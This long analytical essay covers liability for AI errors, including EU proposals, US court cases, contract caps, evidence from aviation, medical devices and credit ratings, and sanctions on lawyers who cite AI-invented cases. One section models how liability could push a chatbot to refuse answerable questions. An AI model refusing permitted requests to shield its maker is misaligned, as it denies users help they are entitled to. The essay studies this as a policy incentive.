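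In October 2026 the European Parliament split over reviving the EU's withdrawn proposal for AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the many companies behind one AI system. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, is already a full rulebook. That answer is incomplete because the Act sets requirements and fines but gives victims no claim for damages.

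### Court decisions on wrong outputs

Canadian and American courts have so far applied old doctrines to wrong AI outputs. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

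British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and he had reasonably relied on the answer. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have checked one part of the airline's website against another. It also rejected what it took to be the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages for pure economic loss, which negligent misrepresentation covers because the customer relied directly on the company's statement. The decision does not bind other courts. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so a company with good testing records might do better.

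In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The court rejected the claim on several independent grounds. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had warned of its limits and the journalist soon established that the accusation was false. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. The judge reasoned that calling OpenAI negligent merely because it knew ChatGPT could make mistakes would amount to strict liability. Finally, the court found that Walters had suffered no loss for which he could recover damages.

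The customer with the water heater is in a better position than Walters, because she believed the answer and lost money. The plaintiffs in two defamation suits against Google also claim real losses. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued over a false claim in Google's AI-written search summaries that the state's attorney general was suing it. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued in Delaware in October 2025 over false accusations of serious crimes. Google asked the court to dismiss his case the next month, arguing that he had misused developer tools to produce the statements. Neither court had ruled on the merits by the end of 2025.

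American courts have also begun to consider whether a chatbot is a product. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) concerned a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court tested that distinction. The distinction resembles the one in the EU Directive and raises the same problem for the heater, where the defect appears only as a wrong sentence.

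### American statutes and bills

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law would bar an argument like the one the tribunal identified in *Moffatt*. It does not create a new claim, so the heater's owner would still have to prove negligence or a defect. The defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the damage, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault.

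Congress has not settled who pays for AI errors. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill, not yet published, that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty limited to catastrophes would not help a customer with a broken heater, and if the override extended to liability laws, it could remove protections such as AB 316. A House Democrat has separately proposed making it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

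### Contracts that cap liability

Between businesses, the contract often matters more than the statute. Developers commonly limit their total liability to what the customer paid them in the previous twelve months, and often exclude indirect losses such as lost profits.

Suppose the example firm pays the developer $1,000 a month, so the cap is $12,000. At a 2% error rate, the firm's 200 wrong answers a month cause $960,000 of harm a year. If the firm had to compensate all of it, the developer would reimburse at most 1.25%. The cap also removes the developer's incentive to improve the model. If all 50 firms that use the model claimed the maximum, the developer would owe $600,000 a year. Halving the error rate would cost the developer $2.4 million and would not reduce what it owes, because the remaining errors would still exhaust every cap.

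Some lawyers and economists think contracts and ordinary negligence law are enough, at least between businesses. A low price with a cap on the developer's liability may suit both sides, since the firm knows which answers carry high stakes and can check or insure those. If developers had to cover every loss, they would charge all their customers for the risks of the most dangerous uses. This argument is good when a large buyer can negotiate, but weaker for a small firm that must accept standard terms. It doesn't apply to the firm's own customers, who never agreed to the cap. The cap cannot reduce what the developer or the firm owes the heater's owner, but if it leaves the firm unable to pay, she may recover nothing unless she can sue the developer directly.

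A legislator could allow businesses to cap their liability to each other but not to injured people, as the EU does. It could also exempt from the cap any failures within the developer's control, such as an untested update. A firm without the bargaining power to negotiate a higher cap can still ask for advance notice of model changes and access to logs. These help the firm prevent errors and may cost the developer much less than a promise to pay.

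### The dispute over the liability rule

Strict liability for AI developers has a precedent in American product law. Sharkey (2024) recounts in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that courts made manufacturers of mass-produced goods liable without fault because carelessness was hard to prove and manufacturers could test their products and spread the losses. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (forthcoming 2027), Gabriel Weil would go further by combining strict liability for advanced AI with punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, for accidents that reveal a risk too large to insure.

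For example, suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm that its developer could never pay for, an expected loss of $10 million. If the same fault has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a small accident first, adding $1 billion to the damages for that accident makes the developer bear the same expected loss before the larger harm occurs. The method depends on probabilities that nobody can measure well. The US Constitution also limits it, since the Supreme Court has held that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation will be valid. For ordinary errors such as the wrong pressure setting, the extra damages would be close to zero, and only the strict liability would matter.

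Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, offers a qualified defence of negligence, partly because negligence takes better account of benefits to other people. In the earlier example, checking and the remaining errors cost $4.60 an answer. Suppose each answer is worth $6 to society but the firm can collect only $4.50. As before, the firm stops under strict liability and continues under negligence, but stopping is now wrong because each answer is worth $1.40 more than it costs. The argument is strongest when the benefits go to people who aren't the firm's customers, because the firm could charge customers more for an answer they value.

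Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, objects that AI activities differ too much for a single strict liability rule, since a treadmill with AI does not pose the same risk as a demolition robot. Henderson expects negligence and product liability to handle most cases, with special statutes for potential catastrophes and insurance for harms that give victims no legal claim. This approach would make it hard for the heater's owner to prove her case, because a firm's records can suggest it took care even if it was careless in ways she cannot discover.

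American product liability would help the customer less than its reputation for strictness suggests. Sharkey explains that it is strict mainly for manufacturing defects, where one item differs from its intended design, such as a bottle with a hairline crack. For a design defect, most courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and some require the victim to identify a reasonable alternative. She might have to show that a chatbot that looked up the manual before answering would have made fewer errors at an acceptable cost, which is close to proving negligence.

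Treating the wrong answer she received as a manufacturing defect would avoid this, but it could make liability too broad. A developer that programs a safety rule such as "give no dangerous settings" intends it never to fail. If any departure from that intention is a defect, the developer is liable every time the rule fails, however careful it was, and has a reason to add fewer safety rules. Under a better test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an informed consumer would expect. This keeps liability strict without requiring perfection, but makes it depend heavily on warnings. Courts would have to distinguish a specific warning, such as "this tool is unreliable on pressure settings", from a general notice that every user ignores.

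Ramakrishnan proposes a different solution to the problem of proof: a malfunction doctrine within negligence. If a model clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance, or did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The doctrine would help a customer scalded because of a wrong setting. It might also have helped Walters show fault, though not loss. Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries, but only where the model's behaviour resembles serious human wrongdoing, so advice that leads to an unnecessary repair visit would rarely qualify.

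Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue against a single rule. They point out that many existing standards let a court ask whether a company behaved reasonably or a design was defective without knowing how the AI reached its output. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on the use and the harm. A developer whose general-purpose model answers questions about heaters, taxes and medicines could then face several rules at once, and lawyers would dispute which applies. But the deployer usually knows the use in advance, and the kind of loss is known by the time anyone sues. A workable version could combine product liability for injury and property damage with a deployer's duty to honour or refund what its chatbot tells customers, as in *Moffatt*.

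How liability affects what companies learn about their own products is less clear. Sharkey expects lawsuits to bring out information about risks, as they have for medicines, whose makers must keep looking for side effects after the drugs go on sale. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Both effects are plausible. Lawsuits reveal most about harms that victims can recognise without the company's help, as with a broken heater, and little about errors that nobody notices. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is inadequate, and in some respects perverse, without regulators or neutral experts who can make developers investigate.

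## What liability did to aircraft, medical devices and credit ratings

A new liability rule can make manufacturers more careful, make users less careful or drive suppliers out of the market, so theory alone rarely predicts whether errors will fall. The best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a change in law or practice affects some people but not others.

Congress cut the liability of small-aircraft manufacturers in 1994. *General Aviation* (US General Accounting Office, 2001) reports that accidents in American general aviation, meaning civil flying outside the airlines, fell from 3,233 in 1982 to 1,989 in 1998. Much of that fall came before the law, so simply comparing accidents before and after it would overstate its effect. Researchers instead subtract the change in a group that the law did not affect. If accidents fell by 20% among planes under the new rule and by 12% among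 other planes, the estimated effect is a reduction of 8 percentage points. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The choice of outcome also matters, because lawsuits or patents can fall without any fall in errors.

### Pilots took more care

Before 1994, American manufacturers could be sued over any plane they had built, including some from the 1930s. The General Aviation Revitalization Act ended their liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once the planes were 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) compared planes above and below that age before and after the law, allowing for differences between models and years of manufacture. Without manufacturer liability, a plane's annual chance of an accident fell by about 11%, from a base of 0.74%. Planes that turned 18 after the law passed showed almost the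 same drop. The effect disappeared in a test that treated the law as if it had passed in 1987. The study's final version put the fall at 13.6%, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Tabarrok, Marginal Revolution, 2013).

A manufacturer cannot redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so the improvement must have come from owners and pilots. They could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer, so they had more reason to avoid accidents. This is the reverse of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Owners retired old planes sooner and flew them much less at night. Helland and Tabarrok also looked at crashes that investigators blamed on weather alone, because the planes in them should be close to a random sample. In those crashes, crews of the older planes had become more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans, and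 the planes had become more likely to have been inspected recently.

The study counts accidents per plane, not per hour in the air, so part of the gain comes from less flying. The results for different kinds of accident also changed between versions. The 2008 version found a fall only in minor accidents and implied that these almost vanished, an effect that Helland and Tabarrok considered too large. In the final version, according to Marginal Revolution, there were notable declines in both minor and major accidents not involving mechanical failure, which are the accidents pilots can do most to prevent. Helland and Tabarrok also caution that pilots have far more safety information than most consumers.

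Because manufacturers were leaving the market, pilots' associations had lobbied for the law even though it took away their members' right to sue. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimate that a 775% rise in liability costs between 1976 and 1986 cut sales of new planes by 90%. Owners kept flying older planes, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% over the next two decades. Other buyers turned to home-built planes, which crash more often. This estimate is less secure than Helland and Tabarrok's because it attributes to liability a collapse in sales that overlapped with a deep recession.

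### Device makers redesigned, waited or lost their suppliers

In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. DuPont and other large suppliers earned little from implants, and many stopped selling materials to implant makers of every kind. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices, leaving out the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the lawsuits. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. Implant patenting by US firms also fell relative to that by foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers, so patients' fear of implants is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

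Congress exempted material suppliers from liability in 1998, provided they took no part in designing or making the implant. Patenting began a gradual recovery four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. They did not estimate how much harm patients avoided because fewer risky devices reached them, and patent counts do not measure health.

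CT scanners, which build images of the body from X-rays, had a better outcome. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation because staff used the wrong scanner settings. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, found that patents on radiation safety then more than doubled relative to patents on other features of such equipment. Manufacturers began with cheap fixes such as dose alerts. Some later revived a method of building images that was slower and gave poorer pictures but needed much less radiation.

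No liability rule had changed, but hospitals had read about the accidents and were willing to pay for safer machines. The case is weak evidence that liability improves products, but it suggests that publicity about errors can do so when buyers can tell which version is safer. Some of the measured increase may reflect a fall in the comparison group, since a manufacturer that moves engineers to safety has fewer working on speed or image quality.

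*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) studied lawsuits against manufacturers themselves, following 45 large device firms from 1995 to 2020. A firm facing mass litigation was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product of the same type while the case lasted, typically seven years. Applications recovered afterwards, patenting did not fall, and the devices introduced during and after a case were safer. Because bad products attract lawsuits, the researchers checked the result against two outside influences on litigation: whether regulators made accident reports public, and a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that shielded some approved devices. One cause of delay is that a lawyer may advise a firm not to redesign a product during a lawsuit, because the change could serve as evidence that the original was defective. A chatbot developer could get the same advice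 about correcting a known error.

### Malpractice suits and the quality of care

Doctors have faced the threat of negligence suits for generations, and many American states have weakened that threat by capping damages for pain and suffering. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether patients fare better where doctors face more liability. Fifteen of the 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics found no link, and the other five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link.

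These results may understate deterrence. Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, note that 21 of the 37 studies measured liability by the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance. Careless doctors attract more claims, so poor care can raise these measures and hide any improvement that liability causes. They also suggest why the true effect could be small. Many patients whom doctors injure through negligence never sue and others sue without good grounds, so penalties fall almost at random and give doctors little reason to change. Few doctors know the law in their own state well, which weakens the incentive further.

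The main challenge to the review came two years later, when Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable adverse events in hospitals became more common in states that adopted caps. The UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022) put the increase after caps at 16%, based on what it considered the best available research. But Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence, including Zabinski and Black, and concluded that caps generally do not harm patients. A hospital association paid for their work. They acknowledge that a study can find no effect merely because its estimate is too imprecise.

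Liability leads doctors to order tests and treatments mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits, which is called defensive medicine. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe research on American military bases, where doctors cannot be sued over their treatment of active-duty patients. Those patients received fewer diagnostic procedures and cost less to treat in hospital. A separate study of births under the same immunity found no clear effect on the health of mothers and babies.

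The standard of care the law sets for doctors may matter more than the damages they pay. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found signs that care improved when courts began to expect a higher clinical standard, but no sign that it worsened when states capped damages. The gains came in areas where care had been poor. For AI, this favours a specific duty, such as checking a sample of answers every month, over larger awards for breaching a vague one.

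### Credit raters became more cautious

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, so it is closer to a chatbot's answer than an aircraft or an implant is. Before 2010, American courts often treated ratings as protected speech, and an investor had to prove that the agency knew its rating was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in July 2010 after highly rated mortgage investments collapsed, made it enough to prove that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate. It also gave regulators more power to punish inaccurate ratings.

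Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings from 2006 to mid-2010 with those of the next two years. The odds that a bond was rated speculative (below investment grade) were 1.19 times as high after the Act. The odds of a false warning, which they define as a speculative rating on a bond that does not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Investors also reacted less to downgrades, which lowered a bond's price by an average of 1.02% before the Act and 0.65% after it.

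They attribute this to a one-sided penalty. An investor who loses money on a highly rated bond may sue, but nobody sues over a low rating on a company that later pays its debts. An agency can therefore protect itself by lowering ratings without learning anything more about the borrowers.

The false warnings are weaker evidence than they look, because most speculative bonds do not default within a year. This measure therefore rises whenever agencies lower their ratings, even if they rank borrowers just as well as before. The change in price reactions is stronger evidence, but the Act covered all American bond ratings, which left no group for comparison. The researchers instead compared industries and found larger effects where Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two biggest agencies, faced less competition and so had more reputation to protect.

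Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, separated the financial crisis from the calmer years before it and got a different result. Downgrades moved prices most during the crisis. Dimitrov and colleagues included the crisis in their "before" period, which may explain part of the decline they found, although they controlled for economic conditions. Downgrades after the Act were more informative than those before the crisis for companies that are simple to analyse, but not for complex ones such as banks. This makes sense if agencies investigate further only where doing so takes little effort. Liability for AI errors could similarly lead developers to eliminate invented citations, which software can look up, without making answers to harder legal questions more reliable.

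The Dodd-Frank Act's clearest effect was on the supply of ratings. It made rating agencies liable as experts for ratings in the official documents for a new security. The agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings, the market for asset-backed securities froze, and the regulator suspended the rule for those securities. The Act also hurt companies that were not party to any lawsuit. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that low-rated firms borrowed and invested less than similar unrated firms after the Act, apparently because they feared a further downgrade.

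### Wrong information sold as a product

A few American cases concern people injured by relying on information. The federal appeals court for the western states decided the three below, which depended on whether the information was a product. If it was, its seller would be strictly liable for defects.

*Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) arose from a 1964 airliner crash near Las Vegas. Jeppesen, a publisher of aeronautical charts, turned the government's tables of headings and altitudes into diagrams that pilots followed when landing. The figures on the Las Vegas chart were correct, but its drawings of the approach from above and from the side appeared to have the same scale, when one covered 15 miles and the other three. The court treated the chart as a product and the misleading drawing as a defect.

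*Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) arose from a cargo plane's crash into a mountain in Alaska. Jeppesen's chart accurately copied the government's landing procedure, but the procedure itself was wrong. The court still upheld the verdict against Jeppesen, reasoning that the company sold the chart as its own product and could have noticed the mistake and asked the government to correct it.

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) reached the opposite result. Two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and ate poisonous mushrooms they had picked, and both needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. The judges worried that strict liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. They also suggested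 that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might count as a product.

An AI answer can resemble either the chart or the encyclopedia, depending on its use. An app that labels a photographed mushroom edible is like the chart, because the user acts on the result without following any reasoning. A chatbot's essay on the history of foraging is more like the encyclopedia. The wrong pressure setting for the water heater is closer to the chart, since the customer reads one technical value and applies it. But a chart has a single purpose and a trained reader, while a general chatbot answers whatever anyone asks. A court could ask whether the company offered the tool for that kind of task, a test that would treat a parts seller's chatbot more strictly than a general one.

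Part of the reasoning in *Winter* also fits chatbots poorly. Putnam distributed a book that other people had written, and an injured reader could at least try to sue them for negligence. A chatbot's answer has no separate author. *Brocklesby* matters most to deployers. If the manufacturer's manual gives the wrong pressure and the firm's chatbot repeats it accurately, the firm could be liable for the same reason Jeppesen was.

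### How a chatbot maker would respond

A chatbot maker is most like a credit rater. It sells judgments, can change them overnight, and would be liable for wrong answers but not for needless refusals. Some added caution would help, because the benchmarks described by Kalai and colleagues reward guessing. But a company can reduce its liability without getting any better at recognising its errors.

Suppose the example firm's chatbot refuses a random tenth of its 10,000 monthly questions. It avoids 20 of its 200 errors, which saves customers $8,000, but 2% of the remaining answers are still wrong. If each refusal costs a customer $10 of time on the phone, the 1,000 refusals cost $10,000 and customers are $2,000 worse off. If the chatbot instead refuses the tenth of questions that contain half the errors, the refusals still cost $10,000 but save $40,000, and the error rate of the remaining answers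 falls to 1.1%. A firm that pays for errors but not for refusals reduces its damages in both cases, so a legislator has to track both the number of refusals and the error rate of the remaining answers.

Suppliers are most likely to withdraw from a use that brings in little money and can cause large losses, as with polymers for implants. The 50 firms in the example pay the developer $50,000 a month between them, and their customers lose $4 million. If the developer were liable for all these losses, spending $200,000 to halve the error rate would clearly be worthwhile. But the remaining $2 million would still be 40 times its revenue from these firms, so it would have to raise its prices enormously or forbid the use. An exemption like the one Congress gave implant suppliers would keep the developer in the market, but it makes less sense here because the model itself produces the wrong answer,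 while DuPont supplied an ordinary material that someone else chose to put in a jaw.

Among AI users, mainly professionals would take extra care as the pilots did. For the example firm's customers, checking costs more than it saves, so they are right not to check even if nobody will compensate them for errors. A lawyer who faces sanctions for citing an invented case has much more reason to check. The table lists measurements that could distinguish these responses.

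| Response to liability | When to expect it | What to measure before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The maker reduces errors | A fix is cheap and buyers can see the difference | Error rate on a fixed set of questions, counting refusals separately |
| The maker becomes more cautious | Wrong answers cost money and refusals do not | Share of answerable questions that the tool refuses |
| The maker withdraws | Possible losses far exceed revenue from the use | Topics and customers that its terms exclude; number of suppliers left |
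| Users check less | They expect full compensation and could have checked | Share of planted errors that users catch |

Researchers could collect such figures as the EU's new Product Liability Directive takes effect, because some countries will apply it months before others. Comparing Germany with Austria, for example, could show whether local firms add checks or remove chatbots. It would reveal much less about whether developers improve their models, because a developer that sells the same model in both countries will change it in both or in neither. The aircraft study had a similar limitation, since it could measure only what pilots did.

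## Making a professional answer for the output

The most widely used institutional fix makes a licensed person responsible for checking what the tool produces, without changing the tool itself. A lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for every citation in it, and a doctor who follows a diagnostic tool is responsible for the treatment. This often puts the duty on the person who can most easily catch the error, since a lawyer can look up a case in minutes, while a client may not know where to look.

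Making a professional answer for AI output requires a duty to verify it, a signature that identifies who accepted that duty, someone with a reason to find the errors that get through, and a penalty. Courts have all four and publish their decisions, so most of the evidence comes from them.

### From the duty to the penalty

American lawyers have a duty to verify AI output under several professional rules. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) matches AI errors to the American Bar Association's model rules. A lawyer who unknowingly cites an invented case in a filing has usually failed in competence and diligence. Dishonesty towards the court is a separate breach that requires knowledge, and a lawyer commits it by defending the citation after learning that the case may be false. Senior lawyers must also supervise how their staff use AI.

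A lawyer's signature applies these general duties to a specific document. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the filing. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel applied the rule to fake opinions generated by ChatGPT, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

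Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a 2019 flight, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. His lawyers replied with a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find the cases. Mata's lawyers then vouched for the cases instead of withdrawing them. Judge Castel found that Mata's lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. He indicated that the outcome would have been quite different if they had admitted the mistake when Avianca first questioned the cases.

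Avianca's lawyers had to read the brief anyway, and exposing a fake citation helped their client. Few other users of AI have an opponent who checks their work for free. Even in court, this check is unreliable because American courts impose no general duty on lawyers to verify the other side's citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief full of fabricated quotations but awarded nothing to the opposing lawyers, who had not noticed them. By the same logic, a New York federal judge in October 2026 ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI errors, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Such awards give opponents a reason to check, provided they can collect. The judge noted that this lawyer had given the opposing lawyers the "runaround" when they tried.

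### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. Demir reports that it listed 2,203 matters in October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. By 23 November the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

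Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in a copy from 12 October. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587, while about 20 named only others, such as judges, prosecutors and expert witnesses. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date.

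Errors by judges are rare in the database but can be more serious, because an order takes effect unless somebody overturns it. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on invented authorities. In May, Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a case where both the prosecutor and the judge had used invented citations. The penalties included a six-month suspension from appearing before that court.

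The database covers only errors that a court noticed and discussed in more than a passing remark. It includes cases that ended in a warning, and some where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Coverage also depends on how easily Charlotin can search a country's court records, which is one reason the United States dominates. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases by late October.

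Charlotin thinks the total is modest, "all things considered". Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* cites a figure of 633,000 civil cases pending in American federal courts alone in 2025. But the comparison is weak evidence of how careful AI users are, because most of those cases may have involved no AI, and nobody has checked every citation in the rest.

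### Why the count rose, and whether it is now falling

More cases could mean that more people use AI, that courts notice more of the errors, or that penalties deter too few people. AI use has certainly grown. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) describes research that detected AI-written text in 3.5% of sampled filings by self-represented litigants in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. Software that detects AI text is often wrong, but the software used in this research flagged only 0.1% of filings from 2019 to 2022. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden 'AI Tax' May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) reports that nearly 70% of lawyers use AI for legal research.

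Detection has probably improved too. Database entries involving American lawyers rose about fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025, which is hard to explain by wider use alone. Charlotin started the database in April 2025, and after that judges and opposing lawyers had much more reason to suspect AI when they could not find a cited case. Earlier errors may have passed as typing mistakes.

The count therefore can't show whether penalties deter. If AI-assisted filings and cases both triple, each user is as careful as before. A court could settle the question by drawing, say, 2,000 filings at random every quarter, looking up every citation, and asking the filers whether they used AI. It would then know how many AI-assisted filings contain a false citation, and what share of those the judge or the opponent had noticed. If the error rate stayed the same while judges and opponents noticed a larger share,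 better detection would explain the growth in cases. If the tools improved but the error rate didn't fall, that would suggest people were checking less.

In 2026 the quarterly count began to fall, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November. Charlotin largely credits better models, but some of the decline may disappear as he finds more cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in his database at the end of December 2025. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the November total leaves 944 from earlier years, so he has since added about a third more cases from those years. A similar addition to the third quarter of 2026 would bring it to about 500, more than the first quarter's 462. The fourth quarter looks like a real decline because it would end near 200 at its current pace, though it also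 has the most cases still to find.

Fewer cases could also mean that the remaining errors are harder to see. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, observed in February that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law. Such errors take longer to expose than invented cases.

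### How penalties have changed

The heaviest penalties have grown a great deal since *Mata*. The table gives five orders that Vaquill summarises.

| Order | What the lawyers did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York, June 2023 | Defended invented cases after the other side questioned them | $5,000 |
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado, November 2023 | Found the error, did not tell the court, blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
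| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | Deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that rested on them | $110,204 |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | Was not forthcoming when the court asked | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | Filed a correction that did not disclose the use of AI | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |

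The typical penalty is still small. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 list a payment of more than $1, with a median of $3,000. These payments include opponents' legal costs as well as fines. The range of penalties has changed more than their size. Judges now strike briefs, order training, require lawyers to show the order to their clients, and refer lawyers to the state bar, which can suspend or end a licence. In September 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing his clients in the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

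Judges also penalise how a lawyer responds to an error, often more heavily than the error itself. In both *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the court wrote that candour would probably or possibly have earned a lighter sanction. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who admitted using AI to revise a brief and filed a corrected version the next day. The correction removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false descriptions of the cases, and the other side had to point this out. Lighter sanctions for honesty are useful because the lawyer is best placed to say which other passages came from the same tool. They would be counterproductive if they became so light that lawyers could skip the checking and apologise when caught.

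Fines alone are too small to make checking worthwhile. Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour and needs five minutes to check each of the 20 citations in a brief. Checking them all costs $500. If the tool invents 1.23% of its citations, the lowest rate among the ChatGPT models that Liu and colleagues tested, and the errors are independent, the brief has about a 22% chance of containing at least one fake. If the only consequence is a $3,000 fine, checking is worth the cost only when courts catch and fine more than three-quarters of such lawyers. Only about a quarter of the lawyers whom courts caught had to pay anything. A penalty of $110,000 would make checking worthwhile at a 2% chance of paying it. A suspension or a lost client can also cost a lawyer far more than $3,000.

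Even direct warnings sometimes fail to stop lawyers from filing fake citations. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* discusses *LeTennier*, a New York case in which a lawyer filed 23 fake citations, many of them after being warned, and was fined $5,000.

### New rules in California and Texas

Several states are rewriting their rules to mention verification explicitly. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would turn existing guidance into rules. One proposed comment would add to the duty of candour an obligation to verify that cited authorities exist and are not misstated or taken out of context, according to LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). Failing to check would then be a breach of candour in itself, whereas Restrepo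 and colleagues ordinarily treat it as carelessness and as a breach of candour only if the lawyer acts knowingly.

Other proposed changes would have managing lawyers set AI policies and supervise the staff who use AI, according to ABA Journal's *California bar proposes first AI-specific changes to ethics rules*. A California bill described by ComplexDiscovery went further by proposing a statutory duty to take reasonable steps to verify AI output and an amendment to the state's equivalent of Rule 11.

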